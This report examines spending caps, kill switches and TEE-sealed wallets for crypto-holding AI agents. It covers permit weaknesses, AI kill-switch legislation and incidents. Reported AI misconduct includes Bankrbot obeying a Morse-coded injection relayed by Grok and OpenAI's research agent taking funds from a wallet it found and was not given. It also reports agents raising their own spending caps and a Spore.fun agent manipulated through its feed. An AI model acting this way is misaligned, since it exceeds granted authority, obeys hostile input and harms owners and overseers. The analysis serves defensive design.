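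In one example, a person asks an agent to pay a coffee merchant at most 25 USDC by Friday. The wallet signs a permit, a message that gives the merchant's address an allowance to withdraw up to a stated amount. The permit shows the correct merchant, amount, currency and date, but the date is only the deadline for submitting the permit. Once someone submits it, the allowance has no end date, and whoever controls the merchant's address can send the money anywhere. A thief who steals the merchant's key a month later can still take the buyer's 25 USDC with a valid signature.

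The same group's earlier study, *Signed but Unbound*, found that strangers could not redirect the USDC authorisations common in x402 payments. The findings are compatible because those authorisations name the recipient and limit when the transfer itself can happen, and a permit does neither. You and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a signed message can meet terms like the coffee buyer's only if it fixes the recipient, caps the total and limits when the transfer can happen. Correcting the amount or date in a permit cannot make it safe by this definition, because the permit still would not fix the recipient or limit the time of the transfer.

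They then generated 2,130 signed messages and transactions and ran 62,979 test programs against them on local copies of the contracts. In 1,680 cases, at least one program moved money outside the buyer's terms. Of these, 265 had passed both a check of the displayed details and expiry date and a check of the addresses against an approved list. Simulating the intended payment before signing missed 840 of the 1,680 cases, partly because submitting a permit moves no money. In one run, a permit for 285.09 USDC let the test attacker take the money 30 days after the buyer's deadline. Some failures involved no permit. For example, an agent that retries a payment may sign two authorisations that are each correct but together pay the bill twice.

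The researchers' checker, Closure, rejected all 1,680 and accepted the other 450. The researchers also wrote most of the attacks, which makes this perfect score less impressive. A separate automated tool composed its own attacks on a sample and also found no violation in anything Closure had accepted. The researchers chose which faults to include, so the 265 cases show that ordinary checks can fail but not how often they fail in practice.

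In a trial with the standard x402 software, Closure allowed a 25 USDC purchase and refused a request for 26, even though the software's own limit was 40. Closure could do this because the wallet had a record of what the buyer had approved. A payment request written by the merchant cannot serve as that record, since a dishonest merchant could ask for more.

Allowances can also let spending exceed the $20,000 bound. If the session key can grant them and the cap counts only transfers, an allowance for $1,000,000 would add nothing to the day's total. It would also remain in force after the owner revoked the session key, unless the owner canceled it separately. MetaMask's rules on amounts prevent this by permitting only direct transfers. A list of approved recipients is not enough if the key can grant allowances, because an approved recipient could use one to send the money elsewhere.

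### What limits would have changed

#### Lobstar Wilde

Nik Pash, who operates the agent Lobstar Wilde, gave it about $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. A stranger then asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $300. According to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA envoie (in)volontairement plus de 440 000 dollars en cryptomonnaies*, the agent apparently tried to send the equivalent in LOBSTAR, the token associated with it, which would have been 52,439 tokens. It sent about 52.4 million, roughly a thousand times that amount.

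Pash put the loss at $450,000. Cryptoast values the tokens at $250,000 when the agent sent them and at more than $440,000 after the price rose. ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar* reports that the recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for about $40,000, because there were too few buyers at the quoted price. The $450,000 figure is therefore a poor measure of what anyone could have spent.

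A limit of 100,000 LOBSTAR per transfer would have allowed the intended gift and blocked the mistaken one, so a cap set in a volatile token can still be useful against an error this large. A daily cap of $5,000 would also have worked. At Cryptoast's first valuation, $5,000 was worth about 1.05 million tokens. If Pash had set the cap at that number of tokens instead, it would have allowed about $8,800 a day after the price rise.

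A cap on SOL alone would not have covered a payment in LOBSTAR. Restricting how much is deposited, as TON recommends, would not have limited the loss either, because the wallet was also receiving trading fees. A list of permitted recipients would have stopped the transfer, but it would also have stopped the small gifts to strangers that were part of the agent's appeal.

Pash advises developers not to give agents guardrails or tell them what they can't do, because he thinks restrictions make them dull. That may be true of instructions to the model, but a spending cap in the wallet works without them. The contract could have blocked the transfer without changing the agent's personality.

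#### Bankrbot

Bankr is a trading service whose agent, Bankrbot, carries out instructions written in plain language. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for each account on the social network X that interacts with it, including that of Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2026 an attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok decoded it in a public reply. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order and sent three billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to the attacker.

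Rambler's *Хакер обманул ИИ и украл $150 000 из кошелька Grok* values the tokens stolen from Grok's wallet at about $150,000, while Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* puts them at about $200,000. The attacker returned 80%. A list of permitted recipients would have blocked the transfer unless the attacker's address was on it, and a $5,000 daily cap would have stopped at least 96% of it. But it is unclear who would have set either limit. A Bankr developer told reporters that whoever runs an X account controls its wallet, and that Bankr and xAI staff do not control it.

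Bankr once had a rule that would have prevented the theft. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reports that the service used to ignore instructions in Grok's replies, but that its developers had not carried this block over to the latest version of the agent. They restored it after the theft. The main weakness of rules on a server is that an ordinary software update can remove one without anybody deciding to.

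A separate breach on 19 May affected 14 Bankr wallets. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that the company halted all swaps, transfers and token launches and promised to repay the losses. A central server makes such a halt possible. The founder of the security company SlowMist suspected that someone had manipulated the agent again, but one victim's description of the theft pointed to stolen private keys. If the thief had the keys, limits on Bankr's server would not have stopped the theft.

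#### OpenAI's research agent

Fuller reports of the OpenAI incident show that its research agent found the wallet it used by itself, rather than already having access to it as the brief account above suggested. On 26 June 2026, during training, the agent had to publish smart contracts on Sepolia, a practice version of Ethereum, and needed test ether for the fees. OpenAI wrote in its incident report, quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, that it "gave no permission to spend funds from an account the model found independently".

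After failing to get free test ether, which had no market value, the agent checked 362 addresses linked to recovery phrases that are public knowledge among developers. It found one that held enough and signed with that wallet's key. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the agent's recorded reasoning, which asked whether this was ethical and then concluded that the funds were effectively abandoned.

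A spending cap would have made no difference here because the operator had not given the agent a wallet. Limits in a smart account apply only to that account, so they don't restrict what the agent does with other people's money. OpenAI has since restricted internet access for such cases and added monitoring.

The incident also gives a reason to doubt the assumption that revocation takes three days. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* reports that OpenAI discovered the spending on 25 September, 91 days after it happened. If the operator in the invented example took that long to notice a stolen session key, the thief could take $460,000 under the $5,000 cap. An operator who watches a real treasury should notice sooner, although OpenAI took three months despite its resources.

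### Who can change the limits

A spending cap does not restrain anyone who can raise it. In TON's wallet, whoever holds the owner's key decides whether the agent has access at all. With Coinbase and Circle, the user sets the spending policy, and the company's service asks for human approval before the policy changes. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in tests raised their own caps when they could reach the approval channel. It concludes that dependable approval requires a trusted device or similar safeguard outside the agent's control.

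At Bankr, a membership token gave its holder wider transfer rights. Grok's wallet held one at the time of the theft. Attack of the Fanboy reports that the attacker sent it as a gift, while The Insider reports that the attacker found it in the wallet. If the attacker sent it, a stranger could loosen the wallet's limits without asking its owner. If a smart account uses a proxy, the proxy's administrator can also replace the account's spending caps.

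For token holders, the main problem is the operator. Anyone with the owner's key can raise the cap to $1,000,000, withdraw everything, or issue a new session key that has no limits. The rules protect the operator from the agent and from thieves who reach the server, but they don't protect token holders from the operator.

The operator could give up the power to raise the cap or withdraw the funds, so that nobody could take more than $5,000 a day. But if the operator then found a serious flaw in the contract, moving the treasury to safety would take 200 days. If the session key also expires after 30 days and nobody can renew it, at most $155,000 can leave the account, and at least $845,000 stays there permanently.

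## What a kill switch can and cannot stop

A spending cap slows a loss, but someone still has to stop the loss. A kill switch is any means of stopping an agent or its spending. As the invented example showed, stopping one does not stop the other.

There are seven places to intervene, and different people control them. The times below start when somebody decides to act.

| Place | Who holds the switch | How fast it acts | What it stops | What continues |
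|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Model company; operator | Seconds | The agent's decisions, until the operator connects another model | Programs already running |
| Host machine | Operator; server company | Seconds | Everything on that machine | Copies elsewhere, contracts on the blockchain, thieves with a copied key |
| Agent software | Operator | Seconds, if the software responds | New actions by that agent | Work it has passed to other programs |
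| Account credentials | Operator; the company behind each account | Seconds, or weeks if an old login has to expire | Use of that service | Everything that does not need the service |
| Signing authority | Whoever runs the signer | At the next request | New signatures from that signer | The agent, payments it has already signed, copies of the key |
| Contract permissions | Owner of the smart account | About 12 seconds to enter a block, 16 minutes to become final | Spending with the revoked key | The agent, and allowances it granted earlier |
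| The stablecoin | Issuer | One block, after a decision that may take days | That stablecoin at that address | The agent, and its other assets |

### Stopping the agent

A model company can immediately start rejecting an operator's requests, and a government can make it do so. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) mentions US export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models in the summer of 2026. An operator can therefore lose access to a model without doing anything wrong. But if the agent's software is set to switch to a second model when the first fails, the agent will keep running after a few rejected requests.

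Switching off the host is more thorough, provided the agent runs on only one machine. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they have no single off switch. The chip maker NVIDIA has designed hardware that monitors an agent from outside its host. NVIDIA claims the hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of it trying to leave its boundary, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

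A command to stop is weaker, because the agent's own software has to carry it out. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or bypass. Withdrawing the agent's logins meets that test if it cannot issue itself new ones. MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, sells a product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a scheme in which revoking one credential also cancels every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. None of these methods disables a copied private key.

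The agent may also have started work that no longer depends on it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with agents under test, gives as examples a task delegated to another agent, an action scheduled for later, and a program that runs independently. It recommends a shutdown controller that works from records the agents cannot modify. The controller cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access, then checks for anything that could restart. If the records are incomplete, it may also have to interrupt unrelated work. The controller can stop only activity that is still under the evaluator's control, which excludes a payment already made on a blockchain.

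Even the fastest kill switch works only after somebody notices a problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists events that should lead to revocation, including a changed prompt or model, a leaked credential, corrupted memory and an abnormal pattern of calls. The paper describes revoking an agent's access as harder than removing a departing employee's. Axios describes tests by Anthropic in which monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks on all ten attempts and reliably caught only eight. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the result doesn't give a detection rate for ordinary use.

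OpenAI's new procedure has staff pause a suspicious agent unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the agent in the invented example has a $5,000 daily cap, a thief could take $5,000 in that half hour, or $10,000 if the cap resets at midnight during it. With an unrestricted key, the thief could take everything, since the Wasabi theft described earlier took only three minutes.

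### Stopping the money

When a signer refuses an agent's requests, the agent can still do anything that doesn't need a signature. It can publish messages, persuade people to send money to its address, or look for another wallet, as OpenAI's research agent did when it needed test ether. Revoking a session key has the same limitation, so both measures protect the treasury but do little to protect anyone else from the agent.

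Turning off an agent does not stop the smart contracts it has already launched. Marino and Juels imagine an operator who tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings by any method it chooses, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The scheme would continue after the agent was turned off, because the contract would still accept deposits from new victims and pay earlier ones according to its code. A blockchain outage is unlikely to interrupt the scheme either. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, although some other blockchains have had several.

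Marino and Juels want researchers to explore kill switches for contracts that agents deploy. One option is a pause function that only the operator can call. To make sure the agent includes this function, the operator could restrict the agent's smart account to deploying approved templates that contain it. But the function would also let the operator, or anyone who stole the operator's key, halt a contract that its users expected to keep running.

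#### Bankr's suspension

Bankr suspended transactions in May 2026 as a precaution and identified the affected wallets only later, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*.

Bankr was sensible to pause before it knew the cause, since the possible causes called for different remedies. If someone had manipulated the agent, refusing its requests would have ended the theft. If someone had copied private keys, the thief could have kept signing transactions elsewhere while customers who relied on Bankr to sign could not move their money away. The pause could not recover money that had already left in either case, so Bankr's promise of reimbursement mattered more to the victims.

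### When an issuer freezes a stablecoin

The USDC contract keeps a list of blocked addresses and checks it during each transfer. Circle, the issuer, can add an address by sending a transaction, without the holder's key or consent. Transfers to or from that address then fail. The tokens stay on the ledger, and Circle can later remove the address from the list.

In August 2022, Circle, which issues USDC, froze about 75,000 USDC at addresses that the US Treasury had just sanctioned. The addresses belonged to Tornado Cash, a service that mixes deposits to hide where they came from. Nobody could freeze the ether in Tornado Cash, and the service's main contracts kept working without anyone's permission.

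Ether and bitcoin have no issuer, so no company can bar an address from spending them. If the invented treasury held $500,000 in USDC and $500,000 in ether, a freeze by Circle would leave the agent with half its money. A thief who expects a freeze will exchange stablecoins for ether as soon as possible. In the Binance theft described earlier, Tether was technically able to freeze the $1.6 billion in USDT, which it issues, but not the 167,000 ether. A token associated with an agent can be frozen only if its contract gives somebody the power to block transfers.

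While its wallet is frozen, the agent may keep ordering data it can't pay for until the hosting company shuts it off over an unpaid server bill. The operator also can't move the frozen money to safety. If the freeze was a response to a theft and the thief also has the key, the thief could take the money before the operator moves it once the freeze is lifted.

#### The duty in the GENIUS Act

Under the U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025), a permitted issuer may issue payment stablecoins only if it "has the technological capability to comply, and will comply" with any lawful order. The Act defines such an order as a final and valid requirement under federal law, from a court or an authorised federal agency, that requires a person to seize, freeze, burn (destroy) or prevent the transfer of stablecoins that person has issued. The order must specify the stablecoins or accounts with reasonable particularity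 and be legally open to review or appeal.

The Act separately requires issuers to be able to block, freeze and reject transactions that violate federal or state law. It also bars exchanges and similar businesses from offering a foreign stablecoin in the United States unless its issuer can and will obey lawful orders. A Treasury proposal would put this into practice, and the department is considering whether platforms should check that a coin's contract has working seize, freeze and burn functions, as O'Donoghue reports in *Foreign stablecoins face new US compliance hurdle under GENIUS Act proposal*.

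Regulators have not finished the detailed rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued its main rule on 21 October 2026, effective 18 January 2027. It left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking (National Law Review, *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*). The federal standards on those subjects were still proposals in early November (Mayer Brown, *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking*, 2026).

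The duty gives limited protection to people who rely on an agent. It requires an issuer to obey an order that names the account, but not to act on a complaint from token holders who suspect the operator of stealing. They would first have to persuade a court or an agency to issue an order, and the operator could take $1,000,000 in a single transaction before they succeed. A state court's order in a private dispute may not even meet the Act's definition, which refers to federal law.

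### An orderly shutdown

Suppose the operator in the invented example wants to shut the agent down because it has begun to behave strangely. The smart account holds $970,000 of the treasury's $1,000,000. The owner's key to that account is at home, and the server has only a session key for it. The other $30,000 is in an ordinary account that the agent's software created to collect trading fees. A separate signing program on the server has the only copy of that account's private key.

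The agent has also left some business unfinished. It has given an exchange's contract an allowance to withdraw up to $10,000 from the ordinary account, scheduled a purchase for midnight, and shared its login for a data service with a second agent on another machine. The operator should proceed in this order:

1. **Suspend signing.** The operator sets the signing program to refuse the agent's requests and accept only the operator's. The key stays in place because the next two steps need it. Payments that the agent has already signed may still go through until their time windows close.
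2. **Revoke permissions.** The operator revokes the session key and cancels the exchange's allowance. Cancelling the allowance requires a signature from the ordinary account. Both changes take about 16 minutes to become final.
3. **Secure the funds.** The operator sends $10 from the ordinary account to a new address whose key has never been on the server, then sends it on from there to prove that the new key works. The remaining $29,990 follows. The old account needs a little ether for the network fees, and if it has none, the operator must send some. The $970,000 can stay where it is.
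4. **Stop the process.** The operator cancels the midnight purchase, changes the login that the second agent was using, withdraws the agent's other logins and pauses the agent. A final check looks for programs that are still running or could restart.
5. **Preserve the records.** The operator copies the paused agent's memory, the disk and the logs before deleting anything. The operator should also compare these records with the public ledger.

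The sequence takes perhaps an hour, much of it waiting for transactions to become final. The last step is easier if the operator has kept logs outside the agent's reach from the start, because a misbehaving agent may have altered any records on its own server.

#### If the process stops first

An alarmed operator is more likely to delete the server first. That would destroy the only key to the ordinary account and leave $30,000 permanently inaccessible on the ledger. The exchange's $10,000 allowance would remain in force, and the operator could no longer cancel it. If the operator switched the server off without deleting it, the key might survive on the disk, but anything held only in memory would be lost, probably including the best evidence of what the agent had been doing.

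The session key would still be valid too. If an intruder had copied that key and caused the agent's strange behaviour, they could keep spending $5,000 a day while the operator believed the problem was over. The second agent would keep its login, and the midnight purchase would still go ahead if it was scheduled with an outside service.

Stopping the process first can still be the right choice. If the agent is attacking another company's computers, the operator should shut it down and accept the loss of $30,000. If the agent can read the key and is emptying the account, suspending its signing requests won't help, but switching off the machine may save what is left. The operator can reduce the risk of losing funds in a shutdown by keeping a well-guarded backup of every key away from the server.

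### Controlling agents through their money

Some people want to use payments to control agents in general, including those whose operators can't or won't stop them. Peter Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments operations, argues for this in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank staff give their own views. He starts from the problem that an agent spread over several cloud services has no physical off switch.

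Most proposals for governing AI focus on the chips that companies use to train models. Denton argues that controlling financial access has similar advantages once a model is in use. Authorities can detect and measure payments and bar people from making them, and a small number of banks, card networks and payment companies handle most payments. Governments already use those companies to enforce sanctions and rules against money laundering. An agent needs money to hire people, rent computers or advertise, so cutting off its payments could be "a de facto 'kill switch'". The authorities could restore access if their fears proved exaggerated.

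He suggests five possible rules:

- registration of wallets that agents control
- tighter management of the interfaces through which software makes payments
- limits on the purpose, number or value of an agent's transactions
- systems that flag unusual activity and refer it upwards
- powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations

The new restrictions would apply only to agents, leaving people as free to manage their own finances as they are now. Denton leaves open whether central banks, consumer regulators or a new authority should be in charge.

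Cryptocurrency is the obvious difficulty, but he points out that most business still takes place in ordinary money, so an agent with cryptocurrency usually has to go through an exchange or another conversion service. He also expects decentralised networks to develop dominant companies over time, such as large exchanges and stablecoin issuers. The freezing powers described above support this expectation.

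Marino and Juels are less confident about the same chokepoints. An agent can choose an exchange that doesn't check its customers, a stablecoin with lax controls, or a mixing service. If it rents from companies that accept cryptocurrency, it doesn't need to convert its funds at all. Registration is also weak because a blockchain address looks the same whether a person or an agent controls it, so dishonest operators would have little reason to register.

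Denton's claim that agents without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale" also looks too strong. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face by linking software vulnerabilities together, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). An agent that can break into computers doesn't need money to rent them. Payment controls are better suited to stopping an agent that needs a steady income than one that can do its damage within hours. They would work best on operators who already use regulated companies.

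### The Lieu and Moran bill

The Hugging Face attack prompted a bill that would act on the models themselves. US representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the House on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account and shut the model down.

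The bill would also let the secretary of Homeland Security order any of these actions after a "covered incident". The secretary would first have to consult the secretary of Commerce and the director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction and unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill sets no minimum damage for this category, so it could be very broad. Incidents during structured testing don't count.

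A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and activity data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

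Two thresholds restrict the bill to the largest companies. The computing power used to develop the system must have cost more than $100 million at market prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year while offering it to others. The hypothetical operator is far below the second threshold, though the company that supplies the model might not be. After a covered incident, the secretary could order that company to suspend the operator's account. The agent would lose its model, but the operator could replace it with one downloaded to a private server.

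Nairametrics quotes Lieu giving "executing financial transactions" as an example of what AI systems now do. But the bill does not let the government stop a transaction or freeze a wallet. To freeze the agent's treasury, the government would need a lawful order to the stablecoin's issuer.

The bill has not become law. On 26 November 2026 it was with the House Homeland Security Committee as H.R. 9917, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. According to the same article, the bill probably would not have covered the attack that prompted it, because the attack began during an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released.

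### A power to pause without a power to take

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects the government's switch to cause more trouble than it prevents. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls the bill "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an intrusion in time. He also fears that companies would treat the legal minimum as enough and stop competing on safety.

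Private switches can also be misused. Whoever can stop an agent can demand payment for not doing so, and a thief, a violent criminal or a government may force the holder to use the switch. *The Law of Stop* warns that an agent may obey a stop command without checking that the sender has the right to give it. A rival could then halt a trading agent just before prices moved.

A good safeguard is to limit what the kill switch can do. A smart account can accept a guardian's key that only suspends transfers and can't send money, raise a cap or appoint a new owner. A thief who steals this key may be able to freeze the treasury for a while but can't take the money. By contrast, a wallet company that holds the whole key can both suspend transfers and send the money.

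Stablecoin issuers don't cleanly separate the power to freeze funds from the power to confiscate them. The GENIUS Act names freezing, seizing and burning separately, so an order can require a freeze alone. But an issuer has to be able to comply with any lawful order, so the same company needs all three powers. The Senate Banking Committee describes the duty as maintaining the technical ability to "freeze and burn wallets". Holders depend on the law and the company's procedures to keep a freeze from becoming a confiscation.

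Even a kill switch that can only pause the wallet can cause losses if someone steals its key. Suppose a guardian can pause the wallet for seven days and must then wait 30 days before pausing it again. A thief with the guardian's key can block the treasury for at most seven days in every 37. If the treasury holds $1 million in ether and the price falls by 20% during the pause, the treasury loses $200,000 that the operator might have saved by selling. The thief could profit by betting on the fall beforehand. Without the waiting period, the thief could renew the pause indefinitely and demand a ransom for ending it.

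The guardian could also use the pause against the operator, as long as the pause also applies to the owner's key and large withdrawals are delayed long enough for somebody to notice them. Token holders would then have seven days to seek a court order before the operator could complete the withdrawal. A pause with no time limit would give them longer, but if the guardian died or lost their own key during the pause, nobody could release the $1,000,000. Giving someone else the power to release the money would solve that problem, but the operator could bribe that person.

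## Agents whose operator has given up the key

A guardian who can only pause a wallet cannot steal from it, but the operator can still take the money when the pause ends. Some developers have tried to build agents whose money no person can take. These agents create a private key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a computer meant to keep code and secrets from the machine's owner, and nobody gets a copy of the key.

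Giving up the key is attractive because outsiders cannot check an operator's promise not to use it. If the operator in the invented example claimed to have deleted every copy, token holders would see the same address and the same $1,000,000 whether or not the claim was true. An operator who never sees the key doesn't need to make such a promise. Nous Research, an AI company that has tried this arrangement, points out that people cannot deliberately forget a password once they have seen it.

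### The TEE_HEE experiment

Nous Research and members of Teleport, a project of the Ethereum research company Flashbots, built an agent called TEE_HEE and released it at the end of October 2024. It posted on X every 30 minutes and could send and receive ether. Its makers wanted to prove that no person was writing the posts or controlling the wallet. Followers of Terminal of Truths had to take this on trust for that agent.

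Securing the wallet was easy because the software could generate a key inside the TEE and never send it out. The X account was harder because people had opened it and might have got back in through a password reset, an old login or a connected app. The sealed software therefore took over the account and its email address, set passwords that no person had seen, and blocked the other ways of getting in.

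The makers disclosed that they had kept two powers. Seven days after launch, the software would reveal the account's credentials so that a person could recover the account or pass it to another AI. The makers could also stop the agent at any time by unplugging the one machine it ran on. Nous Research mentions releasing the account's credentials but not the wallet's key. If the key was not released, unplugging the machine would have made any ether in the wallet inaccessible.

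Traders paid more attention to a token called $TEE, which somebody launched within hours of the agent's first post. According to ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024), its market value approached $50 million in six hours and had fallen to $20 million by the next day. The agent's profile denied any connection with a token. Phala, whose software framework TEE_HEE used, claimed in its post *truth of AI Agent* that the hardware's evidence made it easy to verify that no link existed. That evidence could show that the agent's code did not create or control the token, but not which tokens the developers or their friends owned. ChainCatcher relays a claim that the first address to send money to the agent had also bought $TEE very early, but this does not show who owned the address.

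TEE_HEE's later history is poorly documented. Ecosyste.ms (2024), an index of open-source software, records a change to its code on 7 November 2024, around the time the seven days ran out. The index last checked the code that day, so the entry doesn't show when work stopped.

### Later projects

The closest successor is Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong of Phala developed as a contest among agents. Each agent runs in a TEE and issues its own token. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes the rules. When an agent's token reaches a total valuation of $500,000, the agent can produce two child agents, and token holders vote on the children's characteristics and purpose. If the valuation falls too low, the agent "dies" and its remaining assets go to its parent.

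Spore.fun also has a kill switch that requires no human decision. According to a developer cited in *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), the server stops running an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. Token holders can therefore stop an agent by selling, and so can a rival with enough money to push the price down.

By 2026 there was more infrastructure for such agents. Marino and Juels mention a partnership that lets developers run agents on Oasis, a blockchain network that uses TEEs. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes hypothetical agents that keep acting for people who have died. It argues that an agent can already buy its own access to a language model, because services such as Venice.ai sell it for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. However, Venice.ai is a company and could stop selling access.

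Working examples are still scarce. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of agents on blockchains, groups agents by how much autonomy they have and how outsiders can trust them. The nearly empty categories include agents that manage their own funds, take part in governance and prove cryptographically how they reasoned, and agents that pay for themselves out of what they earn on a blockchain.

### What attestation proves

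Outsiders can check a sealed agent through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code a TEE is running. TEE_HEE's statement had four main parts:

- a hash, or fingerprint, of the software and its settings
- data chosen by the software, which included the name of the X account
- information about whether the machine's basic software was up to date
- a chain of signatures leading back to Intel, which made the chip

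An outsider can check the statement by building the program from its published code, computing its fingerprint and comparing it with the one in the statement. If they match and Intel's signature is valid, the published program was running on a genuine chip. The hardware signed TEE_HEE's statement just after the password change, and the program would include the account's name only after taking over the account. The statement was therefore also evidence about who controlled the account.

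*The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agents that trade and pay their own costs, claims that attestation can also prove that secrets such as private keys were not exposed. This is too strong, because attestation can't rule out attacks that leave the code unchanged. Even if the code contains no instruction to reveal the key, an attacker may extract it through a flaw in the chip or infer it by measuring how the chip behaves.

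A contributor to the forum thread *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* argues that TEEs protect the correctness of a computation better than they protect secrets. An attacker who can alter the computation can also extract the secret, but the reverse isn't always true. This matters for a treasury because the secret alone is enough to take the money. The contributor suggests replacing the private key with a smart account that accepts a payment only with proof that the right program produced it. If the proof is an attestation, though, it depends on another secret, the signing key inside the chip.

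#### Whether the code is safe

Attestation would correctly confirm that a published program was running even if the program contained a function that sends the whole treasury to its developer on 1 January. Someone competent has to read the code to find such a function, and publishing the code does not ensure that anyone has read it. The post that introduced TEE_HEE still has "TODO" in three places where readers should find the signed statement or the software to compare it with, although a link at the end leads to the attestation.

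If the developer keeps the code secret, outsiders have nothing to compare with the fingerprint. Allen and colleagues describe how a language model inside a TEE could inspect the secret code and publish a score tied to the code's fingerprint. They leave open how well this would work against code written to fool the model.

#### Whether the model behaves well

An approved program can still make a terrible payment, depending on what its model reads. According to a developer whom Hu and colleagues interviewed, attackers filled a Spore.fun agent's social media feed with messages about "Betty's token" until the agent acted as if it owned that token. The attackers did not need to break the TEE, which kept people from altering the program, because the program was designed to read messages from strangers.

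### Who still has power over a sealed agent

Several other parties remain after the developer leaves. *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, for example, lists the hardware vendor as the party on which Spore.fun's security depends.

| Party | Remaining power | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware maker | Could vouch for a false TEE if it kept a copy of the chip's signing key | Using chips from several makers |
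| Host | Can switch the machine off, cut its connection, supply old data or attack the chip | Running copies with several hosts |
| Model provider | Can refuse service or change the answers on which the agent acts | Running an open model inside a TEE |
| Whoever approves new code | Can do whatever the new code allows, including taking the treasury | Requiring several approvals, or allowing no updates |
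| Stablecoin issuer | Can freeze the agent's stablecoins | Holding ether |

The model provider also has power over the agent. TEE_HEE sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many companies' models, and Nous Research acknowledged that it was trusting OpenRouter to handle them faithfully. If an agent's model decides on payments, a dishonest employee of such a service could return an instruction to empty the wallet. The sealed software would make the payment, and its attestation would still be valid.

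The power to approve new code is the most important. Any change to a program changes its fingerprint, so some person or rule has to decide whether the new version may use the old version's key. One developer told Hu and colleagues about a key service for sealed agents that can leave this decision to the holder of a single key, a multisig or a DAO. If the operator holds that single key, they can approve a version that pays them $1,000,000. Token holders would then be no better protected than if the operator had kept the wallet's key.

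### When the machine restarts or fails

A program in a TEE loses its memory when the power goes off. To survive a restart, it has to save encrypted data on a disk that the host controls. The host can't read or alter the data, but it can carry out a rollback, in which it keeps an old copy and supplies it after the next restart.

Suppose an agent tracks its own spending and has spent $4,985 of its $5,000 daily limit. If the host restarts it from data saved that morning, the total resets to zero and the agent can spend another $5,000. The host could repeat this all day. A cap in a smart account avoids the problem because the blockchain stores the total and the host cannot roll it back.

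A host may also be able to start two copies of a program from the same data and give them different information. *The Forking Way* (2024) describes new attacks of this kind, called cloning attacks, on three blockchains that use TEEs, including Phala's. The attacks targeted the blockchains, and the paper does not claim that anyone used them to rob an agent. It also notes that each of the three networks derives encryption keys from one secret shared by all its TEEs. An attacker who extracted that secret from one machine could therefore endanger data on the others.

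An ordinary hardware failure may be the greater danger. If one machine has the only copy of the key and its chip fails, no one can ever move the $1,000,000. An encrypted backup may not help, since TEEs often tie the encryption to the particular chip. In March 2025, contributors to a Flashbots forum were still discussing how programs using Intel's TDX, the type of TEE behind TEE_HEE, could survive a crash.

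*Swarm Contract* (2024) proposes spreading the work over agents in several TEEs and requiring the agents to agree before they act. The group could keep working after losing one machine. The design assumes that attackers can't compromise a majority of the TEEs at once. That assumption is weaker if all the machines use the same chip, because a single flaw could expose all of them. Any procedure that gives a replacement machine the key also creates a new way to steal the key, so someone has to decide which machines qualify.

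### Preventing theft and permitting rescue

An operator who gives up the power to take an agent's funds may also lose the ability to move them to safety, correct the agent's code or stop the agent. TEE_HEE's makers gave up the first two abilities, at least for a week, but could still stop the agent by switching off the machine. Stopping an agent this way may leave its funds inaccessible.

If the example treasury is in a smart account with a $5,000 daily cap, and the only spending key is inside a TEE, the designer could allow no override, a pause-only override, or a delayed public override. A pause-only override lets the operator suspend payments indefinitely but never send money. With a delayed public override, the operator announces on the blockchain that the treasury will move to a new address, and the transfer goes through seven days later.

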